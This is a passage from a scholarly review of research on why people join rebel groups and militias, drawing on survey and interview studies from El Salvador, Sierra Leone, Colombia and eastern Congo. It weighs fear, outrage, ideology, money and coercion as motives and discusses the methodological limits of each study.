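Kalyvas and Kocher criticise Wood for not comparing participants' risk with their neighbours', but some of her evidence bears on that comparison. The Truth Commission found that the authorities automatically treated any organisation that questioned official policy as working for the guerrillas, and that to belong to one "meant being branded a subversive". This suggests that members faced extra risk. But a young woman from La Peña told Wood that people who stayed in the area were "all seen as guerrillas", and that soldiers searched them whenever they went to the coast. If soldiers suspected everyone in La Peña, helping the rebels would have added less to a person's risk.

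The sociologist Jocelyn Viterna collected more direct evidence about joining. For *Pulled, Pushed, and Persuaded* (Viterna 2006), she and her assistants interviewed 82 women in 2001 and 2002, from six villages in some of the most violently disputed parts of El Salvador. Viterna used a household survey to identify women who had lived in the guerrilla camps and chose among them at random. She then chose women of similar ages who had not lived in the camps. Thirty-eight of the women interviewed had been guerrillas, meaning that they had lived and worked in a camp for at least six months. Another 12 had collaborated regularly while living at home, and 32 had done neither.

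Unlike studies that interview only rebels, this design shows how far rebels and their neighbours differed. About 82 percent of both the guerrillas and the other women had relatives who were active in the FMLN, so having such relatives could not by itself explain who joined.

Viterna found three main routes into the camps.

| Route | Women | When they joined | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
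| Politicized, through political or religious organisations | 7 | Six of the seven in 1980–81 | Belief in the FMLN's cause |
| Reluctant, during a crisis such as an attack on their village | 14 | Twelve of the fourteen in 1980–83 | No other way to survive |
| Recruited, mostly from refugee camps and resettled villages | 17 | Sixteen of the seventeen in 1985–91 | Adventure or revenge |

The reluctant guerrillas made up 37 percent of those who joined, twice as many as the politicized ones. One reluctant guerrilla, whom Viterna calls Julia, said of the war that "you don't get involved because you want to". Another, Mirna, did not know that her husband was working with the guerrillas until soldiers began coming to question her. After he wrote to warn her that the army was going to kill them, she left for a camp with her child.

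Others could imagine a safer place but could not get there. Soldiers attacked the village of an eleven-year-old, Yenifer, captured her, and made her and her mother cook and wash for them for thirty days. Afterwards the guerrillas offered to escort her mother and sister to a refugee camp in Honduras. Yenifer went to a guerrilla camp instead, because everyone said that Honduran soldiers raped young girls. Her sister was supposedly safer because she had a baby. Viterna later looked for confirmation of these rapes and found none.

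Blanca, aged seventeen, reached the border with her family, but the FMLN's escorts picked her out and took her back to the war, preventing her from making the safer choice to leave. The FMLN needed people, and it expected young women without children to stay. When women say they had no alternative, the army's violence may therefore be only part of the reason.

The women who joined later faced a different choice. Most of the 17 recruited guerrillas left refugee camps or resettled villages where they were fairly safe from indiscriminate attack, so security cannot explain why they joined. Three other young women in similar circumstances refused to join because they were afraid of the fighting. Some parents shared this fear and collaborated with the FMLN partly to bargain for their daughters to stay at home. One couple told the recruiters that two sons in the guerrillas were enough.

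The parents' fear seems justified. An FMLN commander told Viterna that he started with 114 people in his zone, including cooks and medics, and that only 17 of them survived the war. This is one man's recollection of one unit, and some of the others may have left the group alive. But national figures also suggest that guerrillas died at a far higher rate than civilians. Nearly 6,000 civilians died in 1982, about three times the number of guerrillas who died, but the civilian population was vastly larger. If the guerrillas had as many members that year as the roughly 13,000 who demobilised in 1992, about 15 percent of them died, while the civilian deaths amounted to about 0.13 percent of the country's 4.5 million people.

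Counts of civilian deaths are usually too low, but not by enough to close that gap. *Civilian killings and disappearances during civil war in El Salvador (1980–1992)* (Hoover Green and Ball, 2019) compared four lists of victims containing 20,048 separate cases. When independent lists overlap very little, many victims are probably missing from all of them. The paper used the overlaps to estimate that about 71,600 civilians died or disappeared, or between 1 and 2 percent of the pre-war population. Even if the civilian toll for 1982 were four times as high as reported, the average guerrilla would still have been in much more danger than the average civilian.

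National averages, though, are a poor guide to the danger in a village that the army was about to attack. At El Mozote, the people who stayed died. A villager who had left with the guerrillas that week would have been safer for the moment, even if guerrillas had poor odds of surviving the whole war. Most of Viterna's reluctant guerrillas made their choice in such a crisis. Joining may have saved them that day but put them in greater danger for years afterwards, unless they could leave. Those with young children could, because the FMLN eventually moved them all to refugee camps. Several women told Viterna that some guerrillas became pregnant on purpose to get out.

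Viterna's findings are largely compatible with Wood's evidence that people could stay out, because the two mostly concern different periods. Wood's evidence applies from about 1984, and all but one of the reluctant guerrillas had joined by the end of 1983.

Wood's civilian supporters also resemble Viterna's 12 collaborators more than her guerrillas. Nine of the collaborators said they helped because the cause was just, and three said they did it to survive. Marina, one of the three, was referring to food that the guerrillas brought for her family to cook and let them share. The sample is small, but the contrast with the reluctant guerrillas suggests that safety explains some early joining better than it explains collaboration.

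Both studies rely on the memories of survivors. Viterna suspects she found so few politicized guerrillas partly because they served longest and did the most dangerous work, so fewer of them lived to be interviewed. A woman who has since turned against the FMLN might also prefer to remember that she had no choice. Viterna checked for this and found no significant link between a woman's present view of the FMLN and how she said she came to join. That makes the 37 percent more credible as a measure of why surviving women joined. We cannot judge from it whether they were right about the danger, because the interviews exclude women who died, whether they had joined or stayed at home.

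### The missing comparison

To tell whether joining was more dangerous than staying out, one would need to compare deaths among members and non-members of the same sex and age, in the same place and month. In the Phoenix database, men were more than four times as likely as women to be among the dead, so a mostly male armed group will look more dangerous than a whole village even if membership adds no risk. Timing matters too, because the war in El Salvador was very different in 1981 and 1987. Counting by month would also account for people who joined late or left early, because each month would be counted under the group they belonged to at the time.

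The existing lists of victims fall well short of this. Hoover Green and Ball needed only a name, a year and one of El Salvador's 14 departments for each case, but entries often lacked at least one of these. One human rights group had recorded 4,858 killings and disappearances, but only 3,668 of the entries had all three details. These details are also coarse, since a department contains many villages and a year can include both a massacre and months of calm. The four lists cover civilians, so they cannot be used to calculate death rates for guerrillas either.

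Viterna's household survey suggests a better way to compare the risks of joining and staying out. Researchers could ask every household in a group of villages who lived there when the war began, who joined which side and when, and who died. They would also need to trace refugees and use parish or civil records to find families that left no survivors. Otherwise, they would underestimate the danger to people who stayed at home.

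Even then, people who joined may have differed from those who didn't in ways that affected their survival. A strong young man might have survived whether he joined or not. Someone the army was already hunting was in far more danger at home than the people next door. Soldiers had been coming to Mirna's house every day when she left for the camp, so her neighbours' chances of survival are a poor guide to what hers would have been if she had stayed. She should be compared with other women who stayed at home even though the army knew their husbands were guerrillas, and there may have been very few of them.

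## What surveys of fighters and civilians show about motives

Researchers can also ask fighters why they joined. *Joining Guerrilla groups in Colombia* (2007) draws on interviews with 42 former members of three guerrilla groups and identifies eleven motives. The interviews are good evidence that people join for many reasons, but they don't show that any of these reasons set the 42 apart from neighbours who stayed at home. If Viterna had interviewed only guerrillas in El Salvador, family ties to the FMLN would have looked like a powerful cause of joining, although they were just as common among the women she interviewed who were not guerrillas.

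Researchers who interview both fighters and civilians can look for differences in their circumstances, including ones that fighters would never mention as reasons for joining. Civilians can't give reasons for joining, but they can say whether they had friends in an armed group, whether anyone offered them money, and how poor their families were.

### Fear and belief in Sierra Leone

For *Who Fights?* (2008), Humphreys and Weinstein added 184 civilians to the 1,043 former fighters in their survey on abuse by armed units. They worked with PRIDE, a Freetown organisation concerned with reintegrating former fighters.

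Fighters outnumber civilians in this sample by nearly six to one, although civilians vastly outnumbered fighters in Sierra Leone. The two groups can still be compared. Suppose a district has 200 fighters and 9,800 civilians, and 60 percent of the fighters but 30 percent of the civilians had a friend in the armed group. A researcher who interviews all the fighters and a random 100 of the civilians should still find about 60 percent and 30 percent.

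| | Fighters | Civilians in the district | Civilians in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a friend in the group | 120 | 2,940 | 30 |
| Had no friend in the group | 80 | 6,860 | 70 |

In the sample, there are 4 fighters for each civilian among people who had a friend in the group, and about 1.14 among people who did not. Both ratios are far smaller in the district as a whole, but there too the first is 3.5 times the second. The sample therefore correctly shows how much having a friend in the group raised the odds of joining. But it greatly overstates how likely people were to join, since 80 percent of those with a friend in the group were fighters in the sample, compared with 4 percent in the district.

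The small number of civilians makes the comparison less precise. Even with a perfectly random sample of 184, a figure of 50 percent could easily be off by seven points either way.

The reasons fighters gave for joining differed sharply between the two main sides in Sierra Leone's civil war. Of the former RUF rebels, 88 percent said the group had abducted them, and under 10 percent cited its political goals. Among former members of the CDF, the pro-government militia, 70 percent cited political goals and 51 percent said they had feared what would happen if they did not join.

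People could give more than one reason. Because 70 percent and 51 percent add up to 121 percent, at least 21 percent of the CDF members must have reported both fear and belief, and as many as 51 percent could have. If the interviewers had made each member choose one reason, the survey would have found a dominant motive, but that finding would have been partly a result of the question format.

It is also unclear whom the CDF's members feared. Krijn Peters, who interviewed young former fighters from all the factions for *Re-examining Voluntarism*, writes that villages began organising their own defence after 1993, when RUF attacks continued and the army failed to stop them. Chiefs had considerable control over these forces and played a key part in recruiting. A young man might have joined because he feared the rebels, or because he feared what his chief and neighbours would do if he refused.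 The first fear is the security motive Kalyvas and Kocher describe, while the second is closer to the social pressure that Wood looked for in El Salvador and did not find.

Humphreys and Weinstein then used regression to estimate how strongly each circumstance was associated with joining when the others were held constant. People who felt safer inside a group than outside it were more likely to have volunteered, for both the RUF and the CDF. Being offered money and having friends already in the group were also associated with joining.

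The result on safety is some of the best support for the security account, because it comes from a comparison with people who stayed out. But the survey measured what people felt, and it was taken after the war. A man who joined the CDF and survived has good reason to remember it as a place of safety, whatever he thought when he joined. The result therefore cannot replace the comparison of death rates that is missing for Vietnam and El Salvador.

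### Poverty on both sides

In Sierra Leone, people who were poor, had little access to education or were alienated from politics were more likely to join the rebel RUF. They were also more likely to join the CDF, a militia that fought the rebels on the government's side. Scholars have often treated such findings as evidence of grievance. But if people fought because they blamed the state for their poverty, poverty should have led them to the RUF and away from the CDF. Humphreys and Weinstein suggest that poverty and alienation may instead make people more open to violence in general, or easier for elites to manipulate.

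This is a serious problem for the usual interpretation of poverty. It is weaker evidence against grievance, because people who fought for the government in Sierra Leone were not necessarily content with the state. Some villages organised their own defence partly because the state's army had failed them. In May 1997 that army overthrew the elected government, which had come to rely on the village militias, and invited the RUF to share power. After that, someone could have joined the CDF because they hated the army.

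Loyalty to the Sierra Leone People's Party could also have led a person to join the rebels in 1991 and to defend the government in 1996. According to Peters, some early recruits joined the RUF because they took it for an uprising by the party against a rival party's one-party state. From 1996 the People's Party was in power, and the militias were defending it.

Poverty may have predicted joining simply because poor people could not afford to leave and so were more exposed to the fighting. As the war spread, big men and chiefs left the villages for safer towns, while ordinary villagers and young people stayed behind. If this explanation is right, poverty would predict joining even if nobody felt aggrieved about being poor. A regression can account for this only if it includes a good measure of how easily each person could have escaped.

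Some of Peters's evidence supports Humphreys and Weinstein's view that opposing forces drew on similar people. Early in the war, army officers at the front recruited from the same pool of youths without patrons or prospects as the RUF. But he also found that most young militiamen, though as rural as many RUF recruits, were still attached to their villages. Poor young men on the two sides may therefore have had similar houses and schooling but very different relations with their elders.

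Humphreys and Weinstein found some support for every theory they tested, and so concluded that the rivalry between the theories was artificial. They did not test the motive Wood proposed, pleasure in agency. Many CDF members said they shared the group's political goals, but this does not show whether they took pride in acting together, or would have joined if the militia had won nothing. The survey is evidence against any theory that relies on a single motive, but it can't show whether conviction, as Wood understands it, matters more than safety or money.

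### What Colombian fighters said

In Colombia's war, two left-wing guerrilla groups, the FARC and the smaller ELN, fought the army and right-wing paramilitaries. Local and regional elites had formed most of the paramilitary groups. In 2005, fifty trained students interviewed 829 former fighters for Arjona and Kalyvas's *Preliminary Results of a Survey of Demobilized Combatants in Colombia* (2006). Later work on the survey counts 821.

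The students interviewed 439 deserters from the guerrillas and the paramilitaries in Bogotá. They began at randomly chosen government safe houses, but moved the remaining interviews to a ministry office after a bomb exploded outside one of the houses. In two other cities they interviewed 390 paramilitaries who had demobilised together after their leaders made peace. This allowed Arjona and Kalyvas to check whether deserters gave different answers from fighters who had stayed until the end.

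Interviewers first asked an open question about motives, then read out a list and asked which items had mattered most. People could choose more than one. The table shows some of the answers to the list.

| Reason for joining | ELN deserters | FARC deserters | Paramilitary deserters | Paramilitaries who left as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of money or goods | 20% | 20% | 26% | 43% |
| Ideology | 19% | 12% | 7% | 13% |
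| Revenge | 12% | 6% | 12% | 14% |
| Adventure or fun | 15% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Escape from extreme poverty | 5% | 8% | 4% | 15% |
| Running away from a threat | 7% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Forcibly recruited | 3% | 6% | 8% | 0.5% |

No reason on the list was cited by half of any group. Money comes first in every column, but the FARC and the ELN paid their fighters no salaries, which complicates an economic explanation. Arjona and Kalyvas found it puzzling that guerrilla deserters mentioned money almost as often as paramilitary deserters did. One possible explanation is that the survey item refers to a promise of money, and recruiters can promise money that their group never pays.

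Other answers fit badly with the idea that joining was like taking a job. Fewer than 5 percent of the members of each group had been unemployed and looking for work when they joined, though most of those with jobs had only temporary ones. Even coca pickers, who usually earn much more than other manual workers, had left to join guerrillas who would pay them nothing. Arjona and Kalyvas concluded that their evidence did not support greed as a motive, and did not strongly support the idea that people joined because a group voiced their sense of injustice.

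Few respondents cited security either, with only 3 to 7 percent saying they were running away from a threat. This fits poorly with the argument that Kalyvas and Kocher published a year after this report. But the item is narrow. It covers someone hunted by a particular enemy, including in a private quarrel, but does not clearly cover someone who thought his village had become too dangerous for anyone to stay out of the war. In Sierra Leone, Humphreys and Weinstein asked a broader question about feeling safer and found a clear association with joining.

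The Colombian recruits came from dangerous places. In 1999 the homicide rate in their home municipalities was 91 per 100,000 people, compared with 58 nationally. About 34 percent of these municipalities had at least one massacre between 1997 and 2000, compared with 10 percent of all municipalities. The recruits could have joined for safety, for revenge, or because an armed group was already there and recruiting, and these figures do not show which.

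The wording of a question also affects how important ideology looks. Only 19 percent of the ELN deserters chose ideology as a key reason for joining. But when Arjona and Kalyvas asked what they had believed just before enlisting, 41 percent said they had thought they were entering a revolutionary group and 44 percent a group that would defend society. A person can believe in a cause without considering it a key reason for joining. The 15 percent who mentioned adventure complicate both the free-rider argument and the security account, which treat danger as a drawback, because danger may be part of the appeal for someone looking for excitement.

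More than a quarter of the fighters in every group had thought they were making a small commitment and would soon go home, but they served for five years or more on average. Even an accurate list of their motives would give their reasons for making a much smaller commitment than the one they ended up making.

### Which side they joined

Which armed group was present locally was a much better predictor of the side people joined. Among recruits from places where only guerrillas were present a year before they enlisted, about 85 percent joined the guerrillas and 15 percent the paramilitaries. In places with only paramilitaries, 75 percent joined the paramilitaries and 25 percent the guerrillas.

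These percentages depend on how many people from each side the students interviewed, so comparing the odds is more informative. In guerrilla areas there were 5.7 guerrilla recruits for every paramilitary recruit. In paramilitary areas there was one guerrilla recruit for every three paramilitary recruits. The odds of having joined the guerrillas were about 17 times as high in guerrilla areas as in paramilitary areas.

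Few recruits seem to have travelled in search of a cause, since only about 10 percent came from places with no armed group. Only about half the fighters remembered most local people being happy with the presence of the group they joined. Arjona and Kalyvas's later analysis of the survey, as summarised in *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues, 2015), found that fighters on all sides were similarly poor and aggrieved, and that the group present in a recruit's community was the best indicator of the side he joined.

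Other Colombian evidence favours ideology. In *The Relevance of Ideology to Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, Ugarriza and Craig (2013) measured former fighters' ideology by their attitudes, their emotional responses and the way they talked about politics. The three measures were closely related, and all helped distinguish members of different armed groups. In particular, as Oppenheim and colleagues report, people who favoured left-wing ideas and whose families had supported left-wing parties were much more likely to have been guerrillas than paramilitaries.

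A former guerrilla's present opinions are weak evidence of what he believed before he joined, because his time in the group may have changed them. Guerrillas in Arjona and Kalyvas's survey attended political meetings fairly regularly, while paramilitaries seldom did. Ugarriza and Craig found that both group membership and experiences before enlisting influenced members' ideological development. Family politics is better evidence, because a family's support for a left-wing party normally came before a son or daughter joined the guerrillas.

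But even family politics can predict which side someone joins without affecting his choice. Suppose 100 recruits come from an area with only guerrillas and 100 from an area with only paramilitaries. Left-wing families are more common in the guerrilla area. Everyone has an 80 percent chance of joining whichever side is present, whatever his family's politics. (These numbers are invented.)

| Area | Recruits from left-wing families | Number who join the guerrillas | Recruits from other families | Number who join the guerrillas |
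|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only guerrillas present | 70 | 56 | 30 | 24 |
| Only paramilitaries present | 30 | 6 | 70 | 14 |
| Both areas together | 100 | 62 | 100 | 38 |

Within each area, family beliefs made no difference to whether recruits joined the guerrillas. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that they mattered a great deal, because 62 percent of recruits from left-wing families joined the guerrillas, compared with 38 percent of the others.

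Guerrilla presence could also predict recruitment partly because it reflected local beliefs, if guerrillas settled where left-wing families would feed and hide them. Arjona and Kalyvas measured presence a year before each person enlisted, but that does not rule this out, since a group could long before then have chosen a place because it had sympathisers there.

The two findings can also both be true for a simpler reason. A young person who wants to fight has little choice of side where only one group recruits. Where both recruit, presence alone cannot determine the choice, but family politics may. About a quarter of the former guerrillas came from places where both were present. Arjona and Kalyvas report that recruits in such places divided about evenly among the ELN, the FARC and the paramilitaries. This can't be a simple head count, because only about one in fourteen of their interviewees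 had been in the ELN. They appear to have given each group equal weight. The best test of ideology would be to compare recruits from the same contested village whose families supported different parties.

*Are guerrilla fighters different from paramilitary members?* also supports a mixed explanation. It tested hypotheses from earlier studies together, using a database of 1,485 Colombian ex-combatants, and found that guerrillas and paramilitaries had clearly different motives for joining but were also influenced by their surroundings. If so, Arjona and Kalyvas are right that location matters a great deal, but that does not mean recruits were interchangeable.

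Neither finding explains why people fought at all, because everyone in these comparisons had joined a side. A left-wing upbringing might determine which side a recruit chose without affecting whether he joined at all. Arjona and Kalyvas planned a survey of civilians for 2006 that could help answer this question. Without such a survey, even the finding that only 10 percent of recruits came from places with no armed group is hard to interpret, because we would need to know what share of young Colombians lived in such places.

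### People who had no choice

If the 88 percent of former RUF members who said the group abducted them are right, questions about what attracted people to it apply to about one member in eight. For the rest, it is more useful to distinguish people who joined for protection against a danger the group had not created from people whom the group itself threatened. A villager whom the rebels will shoot if he refuses is certainly safer joining, but if the security account covers him too, every successful case of forced recruitment would confirm it, just as every act of duty confirmed Silver's theory of psychic income.

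The share of forced recruits can also change during a war. According to Peters, the RUF first grew through both forced and voluntary recruitment, mostly of primary school pupils and secondary school drop-outs near the Liberian border, many of whom were digging for diamonds. By the end of 1993 the army had driven the group into the forest, where it was cut off from most of the young people it might have attracted. It then raided villages for supplies and new fighters. After the failed attack on Freetown in January 1999, the RUF's retreating fighters and their allies forced many civilians to carry loads or join.

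In Colombia, where only about 5 percent of former fighters said a group had forced them to join, armed groups were more settled than in Sierra Leone. More than half the people Arjona and Kalyvas interviewed remembered combatants being in their community all day and night, and almost half of the FARC deserters had served in a local militia before becoming full-time fighters. A group that lives among potential recruits has time to befriend and persuade them, whereas one that raids a village and leaves before soldiers arrive can hardly recruit except by abducting people. This may explain much of the difference in how often fighters in the two countries said they were forced to join. But people in Sierra Leone also had stronger reasons to say so, because a war crimes tribunal had just begun work and aid agencies already tended to see young fighters as victims of abduction.

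Arjona and Kalyvas consider the low Colombian figure a sign of honesty, since deserters had an obvious motive to claim that they had never wanted to join. But among paramilitaries, 8 percent of deserters said a group had forced them to join, compared with 0.5 percent of those who demobilised with their units. Forced recruits may have been more likely to desert, or people who still had ties to the organisation may have been less willing to accuse it. Thirteen percent of the deserters also said they had joined before the age of 14, compared with 2 percent of those who demobilised with their units, though about a fifth of the latter did not give their age at enlistment.

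Many cases lie between force and choice. *Child Soldiers in Colombia*, based on in-depth interviews, finds that most former child soldiers joined voluntarily, but argues that a sharp division between voluntary and coerced recruitment is misleading. Peters makes a similar point about Sierra Leone. Some young people joined because it looked like the best of several bad options, and practitioners who assumed that warlords had abducted them were often surprised by their loyalty. He also asks why people tend to call a 16-year-old in this position a victim but an adult a volunteer, when both may have had equally few alternatives.

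Forced recruitment also complicates comparisons with civilians. If rebels raided a village, the civilians a researcher meets there after the war include people who escaped or hid. They may have been luckier or more skilled than the fighters, with no stronger wish to stay out. Peters points out that most young people in war zones never join, and that researchers know very little about how they avoid it. He recommends that for every fighter, researchers also interview someone who might have joined but did not. Asking these people whether they ever wanted to join and how they avoided recruitment would help separate willingness from opportunity.

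### Remembering a motive

Fighters who are asked about their motives have to remember what they thought when they joined. The average FARC deserter surveyed by Arjona and Kalyvas had served for six years and been out for 17 months, so he was recalling what he had thought more than seven years before, often as a teenager. Arjona and Kalyvas thought memory was a smaller problem in their survey than in studies of older wars because their respondents had left the fighting only about a year earlier, but this leaves out the years the respondents had spent fighting. In Sierra Leone, someone who joined at the start of the war was looking back twelve years.

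People also misremember when events happened, which survey researchers call telescoping. This could greatly affect what surveys find about motives like revenge. If paramilitaries killed a guerrilla's brother shortly after the guerrilla enlisted, he may later remember the killing as his reason for joining, and the survey would record it as a cause even though it happened afterward.

To discourage lying, Arjona and Kalyvas asked mostly about what people had seen in their units rather than what they had done themselves. This is a sensible way to study robbery or punishment, because several witnesses can describe the same unit, but it doesn't work for motives, which other people can't observe. Comparing different groups' answers, as they did with the two sets of paramilitaries, can reveal a bias but not which answer is correct. Deserters named ideology about half as often as paramilitaries who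 left with their units. The deserters may have been less committed all along, or have lost their commitment and forgotten it, or have preferred not to mention it to a stranger in a government programme.

Civilians also have reasons to hide their views, especially while the war continues. EGAP's *Measuring Social Support During Counterinsurgency in Colombia* notes that polls found high trust in the army even in regions the guerrillas controlled, where the army had done worst. Matanock and García-Sánchez (2018) investigated this with a survey experiment in *Does Counterinsurgent Success Match Social Support?* They suspected that people who depended on the guerrillas for protection, or profited from illegal business under them, told pollsters they supported the army because they feared it might use honest answers against them.

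One common kind of survey experiment lets people answer without revealing their individual views. Half the respondents hear three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half hear the same three and a sensitive one, such as "I support the guerrillas." If the first half agree with 1.4 statements on average and the second half with 1.9, about 50 percent of the second half must agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers could use the same method to ask former fighters whether fear or money had influenced them. The fighters would answer more honestly, but the method gives only a total, so it would be hard to connect a person's motive with anything he did later.

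Another approach relies less on what fighters say about themselves. Tezcür's *Ordinary People, Extraordinary Risks* combined biographical information on 8,266 Kurdish militants with interviews with militants' relatives, and concluded that the decision to rebel was as much political as economic and social. A mother can often say whether the police had arrested her son, whether he had lost his job, and whether his friends had already gone, and she may remember which of these came first. But she may be wrong about why he left, and may prefer a flattering explanation.

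## Whether fear and outrage can be told apart

When soldiers kill a man, his brother has new reason to be both afraid and angry, and either motive could explain why he then joins the rebels. The Greek villagers whose homes the Germans burned needed somewhere to go and also wanted vengeance, and the Salvadorans who helped the guerrillas out of defiance were also in danger. Explanations based on fear and on outrage both predict more recruits after an attack, so an increase in recruits does not favour either.

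The accounts differ more over who joins, and when.

| | If people join for safety | If people join from outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Anyone now in danger, including people who have lost nobody | People close to the victims, including those who are safe themselves |
| When | While the danger lasts and the group can protect them | Whenever they get the chance, perhaps years later |
| Against whom | Whoever threatens them, though they may even join the side that attacked them | The people who did it |
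| Once the danger has passed | Recruitment dries up | Recruitment continues while the attackers go unpunished |

None of these predictions can distinguish fear from outrage on its own. Bereaved people are often in danger too, because the killers may come back for them. Where only one group is fighting the killers, people who want protection and people who want revenge will both join it.

### Attacks on relatives in eastern Congo

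The most detailed attempt to separate fear from outrage comes from North and South Kivu, provinces in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Foreign armed groups have preyed on villages there since the 1990s. The worst was the FDLR, founded by former Rwandan officers and militiamen involved in the Rwandan genocide. Many Congolese militias formed to fight such groups, so a victim of the FDLR who wanted revenge would probably join one of these militias.

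*The Forging of a Rebel* (Marchais, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the histories of 1,537 households in 239 villages between 1990 and 2013. Two researchers spent a week in each village. In each household they spent a day with one man, going through his life year by year and using landmarks such as his wedding or the start of a war to date events. They asked about attacks well before asking about armed groups, so that a former militiaman would be less tempted to exaggerate his family's suffering. By the end of the period, 16 percent of the men had seen an armed group attack someone else in their household, and 14 percent had belonged to an armed group.

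Marchais and colleagues then compared each man's years before and after such an attack, adjusting for his age, his village and the year. After an attack by a foreign group, the chance that he was in a Congolese militia in any given year was 2.55 percentage points higher, which more than doubled the usual chance of 1.88 percent. Because they compared each man with himself, a lasting trait such as a violent temper cannot explain the increase. Other people in the village confirmed only about a third of the attacks, partly because people misremembered the year, but the estimate from confirmed attacks alone was larger.

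Several details suggest outrage. The effect was almost twice as large when the attackers had harmed the man's wife or committed sexual violence against someone in the household, and it lasted more than five years. Attacks by Congolese militias did not make men more likely to join a Congolese militia. An attack on the village chief had about as large an effect as an attack on a man's own relatives, while an attack on another household in the village had an effect 40 percent smaller.

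That last comparison is the most informative. A man learns almost as much about his own danger from a raid on the house next door as from a raid on his own, so if only danger mattered, the two should have had similar effects. But raiders who came to loot tended to pick wealthier houses, and most attacks on households involved theft, so a man whose house had been raided had more reason than his neighbour to expect the raiders back.

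Marchais and colleagues also tried to rule out fear more directly. They had no measure of it, so they adjusted for whether a man reported more attacks than other people did, apparently as a sign that attacks had made him anxious. The estimate hardly changed, but the test is weak because a terrified man can still report attacks accurately.

The effect also depended on whether state forces were in the village. When they were, an attack on a man's relatives had no detectable effect on whether he joined a militia. The absence of state forces raised membership by 3.8 points among men whose relatives foreign groups had not attacked, and by 10.9 points among men whose relatives they had attacked. Marchais and colleagues think state forces suppressed the militias, so angry men could not join until the soldiers left, often years later. That is plausible, but fear could also explain the finding, because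 a village without soldiers is more exposed to the FDLR, and men whose families it had attacked before had the most to fear.

Miners can hide gold, so armed groups have trouble taxing it, and a higher world price makes mining more attractive compared with fighting. In gold-mining villages, militia membership fell as the price rose. Marchais and colleagues used this response to estimate that income outside armed groups would have to rise permanently by 18.2 times the average Congolese income to offset the effect of one attack. They concluded that no feasible payment could offset that effect.

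That conclusion sounds more extreme than the estimate behind it. The local gold price would have to rise by about $24 a gram, or almost 100 percent, which is a large but possible change. The study gets an 18-fold rise only by expressing the miner's extra earnings as a multiple of Congo's very low average income. The calculation also divides the effect of an attack by men's response to the gold price, so if that response was small, a slight error in measuring it would change the result a great deal. In the revised version of the study, the figure is 8 instead of 18.

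### New danger or old anger

Marchais and colleagues revised the study in July 2024 and retitled it *Social Origins of Militias*. The new version focuses on one militia, the Raia Mutomboki ("Outraged Citizens"), and why it grew so fast in 2011.

In May of that year the Congolese army pulled its units out of Shabunda, a district of South Kivu, to reorganise them in the cities. The FDLR moved in. Between 2009 and 2011, the share of Shabunda villages with the FDLR in or near them rose from 5 to 32 percent. When the provincial governor came to hear people's complaints, he told them to provide their own security. By 2012, 70 percent of the villages sampled in the district had a chapter of the militia, up from none in 2010. The militia drove out the FDLR, which the army had failed to do for years.

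The army left Shabunda for its own reasons but stayed in the other districts, so they show roughly what would have happened in Shabunda if the army had stayed. By this comparison, its withdrawal raised the share of men in a village militia by 17 percentage points, from zero.

Shabunda had also lost its garrisons in 2003–05, when a peace agreement merged the main rebel forces into a new national army. FDLR attacks did not increase then, and militia membership rose by only 1.7 points. Men who were already angry were free to act in both periods, but the danger increased only in 2011.

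The two episodes also drew in different people. In 2003–05, almost all the men who responded had relatives whom the FDLR had attacked, and they mostly said they wanted revenge or the militia had forced them. In 2011, membership rose by about 15 points even among men whose households the FDLR had never attacked. It rose by 29 points among men from attacked households, but much of that gap reflects where they lived. Within the same village, they were no more likely to join than their neighbours.

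The growth in 2011 was also concentrated in places that had just become dangerous. Marchais and colleagues counted a village as newly insecure if the FDLR was in neighbouring villages in 2010–11 but not in the village itself. The measure is useful because people there had a new reason to be afraid but had not just suffered an attack at home. Membership rose by about 21 points in these villages. In the rest it rose by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

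The contrast is less certain than it looks. The averages imply that roughly four in five of the Shabunda men lived in places that counted as newly insecure, so the claim that nothing changed elsewhere depends on a small number of villages. When Marchais and colleagues allow for events that affect a whole chiefdom in the same year, the difference between the two kinds of village has only borderline statistical significance. News of a massacre in the next village can also anger people as well as frighten them. The 2021 version found no significant effect from attacks on other villages in the same chiefdom, which is evidence against anger as a motive at that distance. But such attacks occurred in about three-quarters of the yearly observations, leaving few quiet years for comparison.

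The reasons the men gave for joining suggest the same conclusion as the map. The table shows the rise in militia membership after each withdrawal, in percentage points, broken down by reason.

| Reason for joining | 2003–05 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the community | −0.1 | 9.8 |
| Revenge | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Social pressure | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Money | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Protecting himself or his property | 0.5 | 1.2 |
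| Status | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Coercion | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| All reasons | 1.7 | 17.0 |

For 2003–05, none of the figures for individual reasons is distinguishable from zero. In 2011–12, protecting the community accounts for 57 percent of the rise, revenge about 13 percent and self-protection about 7 percent. The study appears to have counted each man under only one reason, which hides the kind of overlap between fear and belief found in the Sierra Leone survey. A Congolese man who wanted to protect his village, his wife and himself would have been recorded under only one of these reasons, and he may have chosen the one that sounded best.

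In a copy dated November 2024, Marchais and colleagues attribute some of the militia's growth to "pent-up revenge motivations" but most of it to communities facing a sharp rise in insecurity. This is a large change of emphasis from 2021, but it does not contradict the earlier finding, because outrage can be a very strong motive for the people who feel it and still explain little of a militia's growth. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 men in Shabunda had a relative whom the FDLR had attacked (an invented figure). Those 100 would supply about 29 recruits, and the other 900 would supply about 135. If the 100 had joined at the same rate as everyone else, they would have supplied 15. An attack on a man's family nearly doubled his chance of joining, but in this example such attacks account for only about 14 of the 164 recruits.

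### Protecting oneself and protecting one's village

Most of the new militiamen said they wanted to protect their community, and few said they had joined for their own safety. A man who accepts more danger so that his neighbours will be in less is acting from conviction, even if fear for them moves him. So although most of the militiamen joined because of a danger, this supports the security account less than it seems to.

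Suppose the FDLR is approaching a village. A man there has a 5 percent chance of dying if he joins the militia, 3 percent if he stays at home and 1 percent if he flees. If he cares only about surviving, he will flee. But suppose that by joining he would lower the risk to each of 200 other villagers by a tenth of a percentage point. On average that saves a fifth of a life, and it costs him 4 points of extra risk compared with fleeing. He will join if he values a neighbour's life at least a fifth as much as his own. (All these numbers are invented.)

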